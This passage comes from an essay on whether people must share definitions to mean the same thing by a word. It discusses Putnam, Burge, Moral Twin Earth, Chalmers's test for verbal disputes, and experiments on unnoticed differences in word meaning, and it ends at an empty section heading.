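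They may also see different similarities. The surgeon sees the delay as similar to breaking bad news gradually, while the chaplain sees it as similar to a lie. Wittgenstein compared the search for definitions in ethics to drawing a sharp copy of a picture in which all the colours merge, and advised people to ask instead which examples they learned a word like "good" from. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't explain how people who learned the word from different examples could mean the same thing by it.

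### Deference to experts and to the world

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms. If he had called a beech an elm, he would have been wrong, even though his idea of an elm fitted the beech equally well.

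Putnam argued that speakers can share a meaning because they divide the work of language among themselves. Many people wear or sell gold rings, but only a few can test whether a ring is gold, and everyone else can rely on those few. He compared such words to a steamship, which needs a crew, and thought that philosophers had wrongly treated all words like hammers, which one person can use alone. An ordinary speaker still needs to know what Putnam called a stereotype, which falls far short of a definition. For "elm" it may be only that elms are common trees that lose their leaves, and for "molybdenum" that it is a metal.

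Putnam's other famous example counts against even the weaker claim that a community shares a meaning only if somebody in it can supply the definition. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. It tastes like water, and people there call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argued that the word already referred to different liquids on the two planets, because English speakers used "water" for whatever was the same liquid as the stuff in their lakes and glasses, and only later could chemists find out which liquids were the same.

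If he was right, English speakers in 1750 shared the meaning of "water" although nobody could have said what water was. This is less certain than the conclusion about elms, because one could argue that "water" was loose enough in 1750 to cover both liquids. On that view too, people shared the word without knowing the chemistry.

*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) describes a patient who has the wrong definition of arthritis. He has had the disease for years and believes many true things about it, such as that it is worse in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief, and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

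Burge then imagines that the patient has the same body and history, and has heard the same words, but lives in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to ailments outside the joints. Burge concludes that this patient has no beliefs about arthritis, since he has never come across a word that means it. What he thinks depends partly on how other people use the word. This goes further than Putnam's slogan that meanings "ain't in the head". According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind*, that slogan wrongly suggests that the two speakers' thoughts are alike and only their surroundings differ.

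The first part of the story already counts against the claim that people must share a definition to mean the same thing by a word. The patient and the doctor defined "arthritis" differently, and they disagreed about whether he could have it in his thigh. If the claim were right, the patient's statement would have been true in his own private language, and the doctor would have had nothing to correct. Neither of them saw it that way. But this depends on the patient's willingness to accept correction. If he had announced that he would call anything that hurt like this "arthritis", he would have been stipulating a meaning, and he and the doctor would have been using the word in different senses.

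### From "water" to "good"

The committee has no expert who can fill the doctor's role. In *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, Rast (2017) points out that the supposed experts on value words are the people who disagree about them most persistently, and that people also disagree about who the experts are. He asks who would count as an expert on torture, and whether someone who tortures often would qualify.

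However, nobody was an expert on the composition of water in 1750 either. Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, applied this kind of theory to morality. A moral realist thinks there are moral facts and that people can be mistaken about them. Boyd proposed that "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of the word so that what they say about goodness tends to become more accurate over time. He thought this property is probably a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, including friendship, health and control over one's own life, and that these tend to support one another.

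On this theory, the surgeon and the chaplain can mean the same thing by "good" while defining it in incompatible ways, because the same property has been regulating how their community uses the word. Goodness also has a real definition, which people may find after a long investigation, as they did with water, but they can talk about goodness before then.

### The missionary and the islanders

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare had already described a case, in *The Language of Morals* (1952), that makes trouble for theories like Boyd's. A missionary arrives on an island of cannibals, who use "good", as he does, as a general word of praise. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, retell the story while disowning its stereotypes. Hare's argument runs roughly as follows:

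1. The missionary calls people good if they are meek and gentle. The islanders call people good if they are bold and burly and collect more scalps than average.
2. Suppose that the meaning of "good" depended on the qualities for which people use it. Part of its meaning would then be "doing no murder" for the missionary and "productive of maximum scalps" for the islanders.
3. In that case, an islander who said that scalp collectors are good and a missionary who said that they aren't could both be right, and they would not be disagreeing.
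4. But they are disagreeing.
5. So they mean the same by "good", and its meaning does not depend on those qualities.

The missionary and the islanders still both use "good" to commend. Hare therefore separated the word's meaning, which is to commend, from the criteria people use to decide what to commend. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism*, a summary of a book by Hare's son, the distinction mattered to Hare because he wanted people of different cultures and generations to be able to discuss morality with each other. If he was right, "good" can't get its meaning from resemblance to known cases, because the missionary and the islanders learned to apply it to such different people.

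### Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons used the same pattern of argument against Boyd in the early 1990s. *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons 1996) argues that moral realists who treat "good" and "right" like the names of natural kinds end up with relativism.

The Moral Twin Earth thought experiment describes a planet where people use moral words as we do, to decide how to act and to praise and blame one another. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* (Väyrynen 2018) supposes that people on Earth use "good" in response to how much net happiness an option produces. On Moral Twin Earth, they use it in response to whether people can will the option as a universal law, which is Kant's test.

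If "good" refers to whatever property regulates its use, it refers to one property on Earth and another on Moral Twin Earth, just as "water" refers to H₂O here and XYZ there. Suppose an Earthling says that it would be right to kill one innocent person to save five, and a Twin Earthling says that it would not. Both could be speaking the truth, each in their own language. Putnam's space travellers would report that "water" means XYZ on the other planet, and nobody would feel contradicted. But if the locals tried to stop the travellers from killing someone, it is hard to imagine the travellers explaining the conflict as a difference in what "right" means. Horgan and Timmons conclude that the two communities mean the same thing by their moral words, so the regulating property can't determine what those words mean.

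The argument does not depend on the details of Boyd's theory. *Moral Kombat*, an article about the same problem, describes how to adapt it to other theories by imagining two communities that differ in whatever local facts give moral words their meaning according to the theory. Those facts can be definitions as well as causes. If people on one planet defined "right" as producing the most happiness and people on the other defined it as passing Kant's test, they would still seem to disagree about the killing. Anyone who finds Moral Twin Earth convincing therefore has a reason to reject the second half of the meaning claim as well as Boyd's theory.

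Hare's argument and this one both start from the premise that people really disagree and conclude that they mean the same thing by their words. That inference relies on the first half of the meaning claim. Plunkett and Sundell reject that half because they think people can disagree about how to use a word without saying that this is what they disagree about.

### The expressivist answer

Hare, Horgan and Timmons think that the two sides use the word for the same purpose. On this view, which philosophers call expressivist, calling an act wrong expresses an attitude against it, or a plan to avoid it, and does not describe the act. The surgeon and the chaplain mean the same by "wrong" because both use it to condemn and to guide what people do. Even if they agree about every medical fact, they disagree because the chaplain is for telling the patient before Thursday, the surgeon is against it,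 and the hospital cannot do both.

Expressivism has an older rival, subjectivism, on which "this is good" means something like "I approve of this". The American philosopher Charles Stevenson complained in 1937 that subjectivists could not explain how people sensibly disagree about what is good. A. J. Ayer saw the same difficulty. If one man says he approves of thrift and another says he doesn't, both may be telling the truth. But Ayer did not think this refuted subjectivism. Plunkett and Sundell report that he accepted the paradox that people never really dispute questions of value.

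Expressivists have to say which attitude makes a judgment a moral one. Somebody who hates a football team does not morally disagree with someone who considers the team morally blameless. *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists* reports that critics have found this problem extremely difficult for expressivists to solve, and that David Merli turned it against the Moral Twin Earth argument in 2008. If expressivists cannot say what a moral attitude is, they can't easily insist that the people on both planets have the same one.

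Peter Geach, who named the Socratic fallacy, raised another difficulty for expressivism in the 1960s. A committee member can say, "If waiting is wrong, we should tell the patient today", without condemning waiting. "Wrong" must mean the same there as in "Waiting is wrong", or nobody could combine the two sentences and conclude that they should tell the patient today. So "wrong" can't simply express the speaker's condemnation. Expressivists have offered many solutions, and philosophers still argue about whether any of them works.

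### What realists say

Some realists accept that the two planets do not disagree, and try to explain why they seem to. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses several critics who recommend this. Horgan and Timmons defended their intuitions against one such explanation in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. A drawback of this reply is that a realist who gives it about distant planets will find it hard not to say the same about Hare's missionary. The reply is easier to accept if the travellers and the locals can still clash over what to do, whatever they mean by "right".

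In *Moral Language and Moral Discovery*, Muñoz takes up Janice Dowell's argument questioning whether our intuitions are evidence at all. English speakers are good judges of what English words mean because they have learned to use them. But nobody has learned the language of an imaginary planet, even if its words sound like ours. Horgan and Timmons can appeal to actual cases instead, since translators have long used "good" and "wrong" to translate the moral words of people with very different customs. But translators know much more about these people than anyone knows about the Twin Earthlings.

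Väyrynen thinks that the objection never applied to Boyd. Boyd held that a word refers to a property only if the causal connection between them helps people gain knowledge of the property. So it is not enough for Horgan and Timmons to stipulate that Kant's test causes Twin Earthlings to say "good". I find this the most promising of the three replies, but Boyd's followers still have to show that moral argument brings people closer to the truth about one particular property.

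### Two layers of meaning

Rast proposes that a word can have two meanings. Its core meaning is the minimum that competent speakers must more or less share to cooperate. Its noumenal meaning, as he calls it, is what the word "really means", and speakers intend it to capture some part of reality. They need not agree about this second meaning, and it may fail to capture anything, as chemists discovered with "phlogiston", the substance that burning was once supposed to release.

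A person who asks what time it is to catch the 18:30 train needs only the core meaning of "time". Rast once asked for two tickets "for normal adults" at an outdoor swimming pool, and the attendant replied, "Well, what does 'normal' really mean?" This was a joke because the core meaning was enough for selling a ticket. One layer of a word's meaning can change faster than another, as happened with "atom". People used to think that an atom was really the smallest indivisible piece of matter. When physicists split atoms, they had to revise this account, but everyday talk about atoms changed much more slowly.

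Rast treats disputes about value in the same way. When Alice says that capitalism is good and Bob says that it isn't, they may agree on the core meaning of "good" but disagree about what goodness really is. Similarly, the committee's members understand one another when somebody says that waiting would be wrong, but they argue about what would make it wrong.

One could object that the second layer isn't meaning, since speakers don't have to share it, and that Alice and Bob just have different theories of goodness. Rast replies that people argue about it as the meaning of the word, and that its connection to the core meaning limits how much it can vary. The committee can leave this question open, because its members are discussing the same subject either way.

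But Rast goes too far in also claiming that people who share a core meaning never merely talk past each other. The surgeon and the lawyer share a core meaning of "withholding", something like not telling a patient what the doctor knows. They still talked past each other, because only the lawyer counted three days' silence as withholding.

### What survives of the meaning claim

Each of these accounts requires speakers to have something in common, but not a definition. If words get their meaning from resemblance to known cases, speakers need roughly the same clear cases. Someone who thought it fine to operate on patients for a bet, but wrong to treat them at all, would probably not mean what we mean by "wrong". An expressivist could reply that they do mean the same thing, as long as they use the word to condemn. With words like "elm" and "arthritis", speakers have to defer to the same experts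 or be talking about the same thing, though they can be badly wrong about what it is. For Boyd, the same property has to regulate their use of "good". Rast requires only a core meaning good enough for cooperation.

The claim still holds for words that exist only because someone stipulated their meaning. Nobody can share the meaning of "raimex" without learning what its inventor stipulated, or picking up the meaning from someone who has learned it. The claim also holds for an ordinary word when a speaker insists on giving it a private meaning, as Burge's patient might have done.

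Suppose a surgeon defines "wrong" as "harmful to the patient" and a chaplain defines it as "contrary to the duty of honesty". These definitions might be rival theories of the same thing. To find out, a colleague could ask the surgeon about a doctor who secretly photographs an unconscious patient without harming the patient. If the surgeon says that this would be wrong too, and that he should change his definition, he was using the word with the same meaning as everyone else but had defined it badly. If he says that he only ever meant "harmful", and that the chaplain can use the word for dishonesty if she likes, they meant different things and were not really disagreeing.

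## Verbal disputes and how to detect them

If the surgeon means only "harmful" by "wrong", and the chaplain means only "dishonest", they could argue at length while disagreeing only about a word. The best-known story about such an argument comes from *What Pragmatism Means* (1907), by the American philosopher William James. On a camping trip, James returned from a walk to find the rest of the party in a fierce dispute about an imaginary squirrel. The squirrel clings to one side of a tree trunk while a man stands on the other side. The man runs round the tree to see it, but the squirrel moves round just as fast and always keeps the trunk between them. The man certainly goes round the tree, and the squirrel is on the tree, but the party disagreed about whether he goes round the squirrel.

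The campers were evenly split and wanted James to break the tie. He told them the answer depended on what they meant by "going round". If it means passing from the north of the squirrel to its east, south and west, the man goes round it. If it means being first in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, he doesn't, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time. Most accepted this, but one or two called it a "shuffling evasion" and said they had meant plain English "round".

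The campers agreed about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment, so watching real squirrels would not have settled their dispute. New evidence may resolve a disagreement about facts, but it can't resolve a purely verbal dispute, because the people in it already agree about everything the evidence could show. This is the best reason to check what the words mean early in an argument.

### What makes a dispute verbal

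David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) starts from the idea that the parties to a verbal dispute agree on the relevant facts and differ only over the language for describing them. This idea is hard to state precisely.

On one definition, a dispute over a sentence is verbal if the two sides would define the sentence differently but agree on whether it is true under each definition. The squirrel dispute fits this definition, but people also have verbal disputes about words they can't define. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, although he knows that the naturalist Linnaeus has pointed out its lungs and warm blood. The two could agree that whales are like fish on the surface and like mammals in the ways that matter to biologists. They would then differ only over which similarity should determine whether a whale is called a fish, and neither needs a clear definition of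 "fish" to disagree about that.

Under another proposal, which does not rely on definitions, a dispute is verbal if the two sides use the same sentence to express different propositions, p and q, so that one side asserts p, the other denies q, and both accept that p is true and q is false. Chalmers thinks this is too narrow, and changes the squirrel story to show why. Suppose that all the campers mean by "go round" whatever English speakers in general mean by it, much as Putnam deferred to experts about "elm", and that English speakers use it only in the compass sense. Then one camper asserts that the man goes round the squirrel, and the other denies the same proposition and is mistaken. Their dispute is not verbal under the proposal, yet it is just as pointless as before, and they could still end it by finding out what "go round" means.

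Real speakers get into this position too. *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) quotes an example from the philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson. An American says more than seven billion people live on earth. A German replies, in English, that there are far fewer, because he thinks "billion" means the same as the German *Billion*, which is a thousand times larger. Both intend to speak ordinary English, so the German has contradicted the American and said something false, even though they don't disagree about how many people there are.

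Chalmers therefore prefers a broader account, on which a dispute over a sentence is verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. If the dispute arises only partly for this reason, it is partly verbal, and he thinks many philosophical disputes are partly verbal.

Cohnitz objects that this account credits every speaker with beliefs about what words mean, while young children use words competently before they can think about their meanings. Even the German's beliefs about meaning are hard to fault, since he believes that "seven billion people" means seven billion people. Cohnitz would look instead at how each speaker is disposed to apply the word to possible cases. This probably improves the theory, but it makes little difference to Chalmers's rough test, which is whether reasonable people would agree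 about the sentence if they agreed about the word. In an example from Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, people who agree on the meaning of "killed" may still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy. Chalmers is willing to call the cases of deference "schmerbal disputes" if anyone objects that they aren't really "verbal".

A dispute can be pointless without being verbal. James advised asking what practical difference it would make if one side were right, and this often reveals that an argument is about words. But two people could argue about whether the first 10¹⁰⁰ digits of pi contain an even number of odd digits. The answer would probably make no practical difference, yet they would still disagree about mathematics, not words.

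Whether a dispute is verbal also depends on who is having it. James's campers had a verbal dispute over "The man goes round the squirrel", but two people could have a real dispute over the same sentence if they agreed that the man went round some animal and disagreed about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse. On the hospital committee, the surgeon and the lawyer are having a verbal dispute over "The doctor is withholding information", because they differ only over whether three days' silence counts as withholding. But if another member asserts the same sentence because she suspects that the doctor never means to tell the patient, she and the surgeon have a real and important disagreement. It is therefore risky to dismiss a whole debate, such as the one about free will, as merely verbal without saying whose disagreement one means.

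### The method of elimination

Comparing the two sides' definitions of a word is an unreliable way to detect a verbal dispute. People who mean the same thing by a word may define it differently, as Burge's patient and his doctor did with "arthritis", or may be unable to define it.

Chalmers proposes a test that does not require anyone to define the word. He calls it the method of elimination:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with its obvious synonyms.
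2. Using the words that remain, look for a sentence that the parties still disagree about. It must be one that would at least partly settle the original dispute if they settled it, and it must not be about how to use the banned word.
3. If they find such a sentence, and their disagreement over it is not verbal, the original dispute was not wholly verbal either. They can argue about the new sentence instead. If they suspect that the new disagreement is also verbal, they can ban another word and repeat the test.
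4. If they can't find one, the original dispute was probably verbal. There is an exception for very basic words.

The new sentence only has to capture some part of what the parties disagree about, even if it differs in meaning from the old one. Finding such a sentence is much easier than defining a contested word.

When the committee bans the word "withholding", the surgeon and the lawyer discover that they agree about what the doctor plans to say and when. They may find nothing else to argue about. But if the lawyer says the doctor needs the patient's permission to wait three days and the surgeon disagrees, they have a real disagreement, which they can discuss without first deciding what counts as withholding.

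*Taboo Your Words* (Yudkowsky 2008) recommends much the same procedure, named after a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. In its example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. Without the word "sound", Albert says that the tree causes acoustic vibrations, and Barry says that it causes no auditory experiences, so both can be right. Banning a word can also reveal a disagreement hidden by its shared use. Albert and Barry might both call Socrates "human" even though only one of them expects him to die if he drinks hemlock.

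Yudkowsky says that people in philosophical difficulties should first try to think without the troublesome word rather than define it, and should not invent a new word to replace it. A plain description can still be ambiguous. Readers pointed out that his description of baseball without its usual vocabulary, as a group contest with a wooden cylinder and a thrown spheroid, also fits rounders. This is one reason to repeat the test when the new sentence seems unclear.

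In *Words Matter*, Vermeulen (2013) finds several faults in the method. The first is in the stricter version of step 2 in Chalmers's article, which requires that if the parties accepted the new sentence as true, they would also accept the original. In a simplified version of her example, two people disagree about whether John is without a car. They could agree that he no longer has his Toyota and still disagree about whether he is without a car, because one of them thinks he has just bought a BMW. Whether he has the Toyota is still relevant to their dispute. The words "at least partly" in step 2 above, which come from Chalmers's later version, seem to deal with this problem.

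Vermeulen's other main complaint is that the method helps only the people who use it. Two philosophers who stop saying "terrorism" may sort out their own argument, but the word stays unclear for everyone else, and the next two people who argue about it are likely to get confused in the same way. She would rather improve the word by giving it a meaning that suits the debate's purposes. This is good advice for a field of research, which will need its vocabulary for decades, but a committee that has to answer one doctor by Thursday can usually just ban the word.

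### Free will with and without the phrase

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including what people choose. Compatibilists think people could have free will even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists disagree. Philosophers since at least David Hume, in the eighteenth century, have suspected that some of this debate is about words.

Suppose a compatibilist and an incompatibilist agree to stop using the term "free will". The compatibilist might then say that people can be morally responsible for their actions even if determinism is true, and the incompatibilist might deny it. This looks like a real disagreement, though they should check that they mean the same thing by "morally responsible".

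Two other people might try the same thing and find that they have nothing left to argue about. Both think that determinism leaves room for some moral responsibility, perhaps enough for people to blame someone who breaks a promise, but rules out the stronger kind that would make a criminal deserve to suffer. If they agree about everything else too, they disagree only about whether the phrase "free will" requires the stronger kind.

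Chalmers suggests that P. F. Strawson and his son Galen may really have disagreed about moral responsibility, while J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom may have agreed about it but used "free will" differently. For some other philosophers, the underlying disagreement is about whether people could have acted otherwise.

There is a variant of the method for disputes in which each side has its own answer to a question like "What is freedom?" Chalmers calls it the subscript gambit. The parties ban "freedom" and replace it with two new terms, one for each answer:

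- Freedom₁ is the ability to do what one wants.
- Freedom₂ is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices.

They then ask whether they disagree about freedom₁ or freedom₂. One may think that moral responsibility requires freedom₂, and the other that freedom₁ is enough. That would be a real disagreement, and a clearer one than before. But they may agree that freedom₁ brings a weaker form of moral responsibility and is somewhat valuable, and that freedom₂ would be more valuable still. In that case, their dispute about the nature of freedom was probably verbal.

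This variant does use definitions, but only stipulative ones, like the definition of "raimex". The two sides don't have to agree on a correct account of freedom.

Even a correct definition might not do much to resolve a dispute. In *Conceptual Analysis and Ordinary Language Philosophy*, Chalmers imagines a compatibilist who successfully argues that "free will" refers to the ability to do what one wants. The incompatibilist can accept this and keep her view by replying that free will, in that sense, does not make anybody morally responsible. The definition would settle their argument only if they already agreed that free will has a certain connection to moral responsibility. Chalmers calls this kind of assumption a role premise.

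The chaplain could run into the same problem. If she persuaded the committee that "wrong" means "contrary to the duty of honesty", the surgeon could say that doctors sometimes ought to do wrong in this sense. She would probably answer that nobody ought to do what is wrong. Most people would grant this role premise, but it gives the surgeon a good reason to reject her definition.

### "But which one is really freedom?"

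Somebody might still feel that the main question is open after all this. The two sides agree about everything freedom₁ and freedom₂ can do but disagree about which is really freedom. James's stubborn campers seem to have felt much the same about "round".

Chalmers replies that it is hard to see what this disagreement could be about. The two sides might disagree about which ability English speakers call "freedom", which is a question for a linguist, or about which ability fits people's ordinary concept of freedom, which is a question for a psychologist. Neither answer would tell them anything new about whom to blame or what to value.

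He imagines a prize that pays out only if the man goes round the squirrel. The answer would then matter, but people could still settle it by checking how English speakers use "go round". He contrasts this with a dispute about the exact position of a particle, which would normally be pointless too. If the path of an asteroid heading for the earth depended on the particle, the answer would matter, but nobody could find it by studying how people talk.

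Koslicki and Massin, in *A Socratic Essentialist Defense of Non-Verbal Definitional Disputes* (2023), deny that disputes about definitions always come down to how people use words or concepts. The history of chemistry seems to support them, since the chemists who found out what gold is were studying a metal, not the word "gold".

Chalmers can agree that the chemists made a discovery, because they found out which feature of the metal explains its behavior and could have reported this without the word. He says much the same about the definition of a limit, which showed mathematicians what sort of property could serve the purposes they needed limits for. He advises asking what people want X to do and what could do it, instead of asking what X is. This seems to leave nothing out in the case of freedom. It is less clear that it works for moral words, since anyone who asks what people *should*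 want from an account of "wrong" is already using a moral word.

### Words that may be too basic to ban

If a language had only one moral word, "good", speakers who banned it could no longer state their moral disagreements, but they might still have them. Chalmers thinks something similar can happen in English.

He imagines a Kantian and a consequentialist who disagree about what makes an act right. The consequentialist says it is the act's consequences, while the Kantian says it is another kind of feature, such as passing Kant's test. They ban "right" and call the two features right₁ and right₂. They still disagree about whether people ought always to do what is right₁. But "ought" is so close to "right" that this is hardly progress, so they ban "ought" too. Once they have banned every moral word, they may agree about all the facts of a case, including who lied and who got hurt, and have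 no way left to state their disagreement.

Step 4 would class their dispute as verbal, but Chalmers thinks that it may well be real and that they have merely run out of words to state it. He calls this a bedrock dispute, and the concepts behind such disputes bedrock concepts. A moral "ought" is one of his candidates. Another is consciousness, since people might agree on everything else about mice and still disagree about whether mice are conscious.

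Anyone who dislikes the result of the test could abuse this exception by claiming that the disputed word is bedrock. Chalmers says that people can invoke it only rarely. If two people agree about everything else about an object and disagree only about whether it is a car, they are obviously arguing about the word "car". But he admits that he has no foolproof way to tell which concepts are bedrock, and the answer depends partly on one's philosophy. A subjectivist who thinks that moral claims report people's preferences could say that the Kantian and the consequentialist were having a verbal dispute. Yudkowsky tells people to describe only what they can observe and the mechanisms behind it, which seems to leave no room for a bedrock "ought".

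Cohnitz thinks the exception is too generous to philosophers, because they spend so much of their time arguing about basic concepts. He takes up another of Chalmers's examples, in which two apples are lying on a table. Humans say there are two objects on it, and Martians say there are three, because they also count the pair as an object. The two species could end the dispute by agreeing that there are two "h-objects" and three "m-objects". But suppose each has its own basic concept of existence, which it can't analyse any further. The humans might still insist that the third object doesn't really exist, and the Martians that it does. On Chalmers's account, this would be a real dispute. Cohnitz calls it a deep conceptual disagreement, in which he thinks the two sides are still talking past each other but can no longer find this out by distinguishing senses of a word.

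The surgeon and the chaplain could be in the same position with "ought", and banning words would not reveal it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether moral disputes are real, but less serious for the committee, because its members want the doctor to do incompatible things whatever they mean by "ought".

So the committee has little reason to define "wrong" first. The members can state their disagreement without the word unless it is bedrock, in which case they can't clarify the dispute in more basic terms and a definition is unlikely to help. They should try the ban either way, because it will bring out any disagreements about facts. Without "wrong", "ought" or "acceptable", the chaplain may say that the news could change the patient's mind about the operation, and the surgeon may say that it couldn't. The doctor can learn more about this by asking the patient, before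 Thursday, how much they want to know.

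## Experiments on differences in meaning that people do not notice

Banning a word helps only people who suspect the word is causing trouble. The surgeon on the hospital committee expects colleagues with different definitions to notice the problem within five minutes. The communication claim rests on two assumptions, that they often won't notice and that defining the words first would help. The first could easily be true even if the second were false, and researchers have mostly studied them separately.

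### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence officials reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union and its satellites that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was on the board that had agreed to the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

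Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. One had meant odds of about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest something in between, even though they had gone over the text together. It was the 29th such report in about five months, and Kent wondered whether they had really agreed about any of the others.

After this, the surgeon's five minutes look optimistic. But Kent's colleagues on the board may not have misunderstood one another in quite the way the communication claim suggests. They disagreed about what the Soviets would do about Yugoslavia, and a vague phrase let them all sign the same sentence without arguing, so nobody asked for a definition. James's campers were in the opposite position, since they agreed about the squirrel and argued about a word.

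In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reports a survey that showed general agreement about the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about the other expressions.

### Is it justice to rob a thief?

Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019), in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, looked for unnoticed differences in what people mean by 20 everyday words. They recruited 104 people online and excluded 11, mostly for inconsistent answers. Half the participants worked with ten political words, such as "justice", "equality" and "honesty", and the other half with ten common ones, such as "good", "friend" and "day".

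The participants read short descriptions and chose between a word and its opposite. For example, they chose whether stealing a thief's stolen property is justice or injustice, whether making true but misleading statements is honest or dishonest, and whether it is good or bad that a building full of murderers was destroyed. They also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. Each description came up again in slightly different words, and the participants who remained in the study gave the same answer both times in 86% of cases.

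The researchers grouped people who gave similar answers and estimated that each word had about five such groups, or variants of the concept. The figure was much the same for "day" as for "justice". Participants nearly always expected most people to agree with them, and their second most common guess was that all 100 would.

Martí and colleagues chose cases that were likely to divide people because they wanted a rough idea of the maximum variation. Easier cases would have produced fewer variants. This is a fair way to look for differences, but it doesn't show how often they come up in conversation.

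The results for moral words have a more serious problem. Two people may mean the same thing by "good" and disagree about the building full of murderers only because they disagree about whether murderers deserve to die. The method would put them in different groups, just as it would separate Hare's missionary from the islanders. So the five variants of "good" may only be five sets of moral opinions. The result for "day" is easier to accept, because people who disagree about whether dusk is day or night presumably agree about how dark it is.

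### How to count concepts of a penguin

The same group ran a much larger study without choosing cases to divide people. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people to judge similarities. Half of the people compared animals and half compared American politicians. Each person had one target, such as a finch, and answered questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" The other nine animals make 36 pairs, and each person saw every pair twice. People gave the same answer both times for 88% of the pairs, so they weren't guessing.

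To count the variants of a concept, the researchers treated each person's answers as a string of 36 choices and used a computer program to sort the people into groups. One big group would be simple, but it would predict individual answers badly. A separate group for each person would fit the answers perfectly, but it would be no simpler than the answers themselves. The program uses probabilities to find a compromise. Before it takes any answers into account, it gives each way of sorting n people into groups of sizes x₁, x₂, …, xₖ this probability:

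(x₁ − 1)! × (x₂ − 1)! × … × (xₖ − 1)! / n!

For ten people, this comes to 1 in 10 for a single group and 1 in 3,628,800 for ten groups of one. The program therefore splits people into more groups only if their answers differ enough to outweigh this bias toward fewer groups. The researchers set the probability that two members of a group give the same answer at 88%, because that is how often people repeated their own answer when asked the same question again. If two people agree much less often than this, they probably belong in different groups. A variant is therefore roughly a group of people who agree with one another as often as each agrees with themselves.

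A sample will miss some of the rarer variants. The researchers estimated how many with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have failed to catch. In its basic form, the method adds about f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of groups found, where f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. If a large sample contained four groups of one and two groups of two, about four more groups would probably be missing from it.

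Marti and colleagues tested about 100 people per word and found 5 to 13 variants of meaning for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Two people picked at random had at best a 70% chance of sharing a variant for an animal, and a 33% chance for a politician. In a second experiment, 1,000 other people answered yes-or-no questions such as whether a finch is smart, and the numbers of variants were similar. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

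Marti and colleagues also report that people matched one another's answers only 50% of the time on average, which is no better than tossing coins. This figure is puzzling because, if a fraction p of people choose one of two answers, two random people match with probability p² + (1 − p)². That probability is never less than one half, and it is 0.68 when people split 80 to 20. An average of 50% would therefore mean that almost every question divided people evenly. Yet the paper also describes questions on which more than 80% agreed, so it would be unwise to rely much on the 50% figure.

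Participants thought that about two thirds of other people would agree with them, whether the true share was close to zero or close to 80%. They raised their guesses only when agreement was higher than that. Two thirds is a reasonable guess for somebody who knows nothing about a question, since most people are in the majority, but people in tiny minorities made the same guess.

### Meanings or beliefs?

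It is less clear that these people meant different things by their words. A Democrat and a Republican may give different answers about Joe Biden, but "Joe Biden" refers to the same man for both of them. Otherwise they could hardly disagree about him. Psychologists often use "concept" for everything a person associates with a word, including beliefs about what the word refers to. Burge's patient had an unusual concept of arthritis in this sense, but his doctor could still correct him.

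Similarity ratings are also an indirect measure of what people associate with a word. Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, mention an older experiment in which young children and adults explained how a cloud is like a sponge. The children tended to say that both are soft and fluffy, and the adults that both can hold water and release it later. So a child and an adult could agree that clouds and sponges are similar while thinking about them in quite different ways. Two people might also know the same facts about penguins, but one might compare them with chickens because both are birds, and the other with seals because both swim.

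Even when people apply a word differently, they may just be unsure about a borderline case. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (2025), Liu, Marjieh and colleagues tried to separate such cases from real differences in concept. They had 253 people take turns adjusting cartoon faces, one feature at a time, to look as happy, sad or ambiguous as possible, and then had 684 other people rate the faces. If all disagreement came from borderline cases, people should have agreed about the happiest faces.

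People disagreed most about whether an expression was positive or negative when the face was ambiguous. But their ratings of how happy a face was varied more for clearly happy faces than for ambiguous ones. They agreed more about which emotions a face did not show, for example that a happy face wasn't sad. The variation in ratings of clearly happy faces suggests that borderline cases don't explain all the disagreement, although two people can rate the same smile as "fairly happy" and "extremely happy" without meaning different things by "happy".

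Researchers can get better evidence by asking people directly what they counted when they answered a question. *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication* (Duan and Lupyan, 2023) describes a 2000 study of an American government survey question about whether people had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. About half the respondents counted only puffs they inhaled, and the other half counted all puffs. Some 23% counted only cigarettes they finished, while 54% counted any cigarette they had puffed even once. They also disagreed about whether clove cigarettes and marijuana counted. Two people with the same smoking history could therefore give opposite answers without the survey staff knowing.

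### When a difference does no harm

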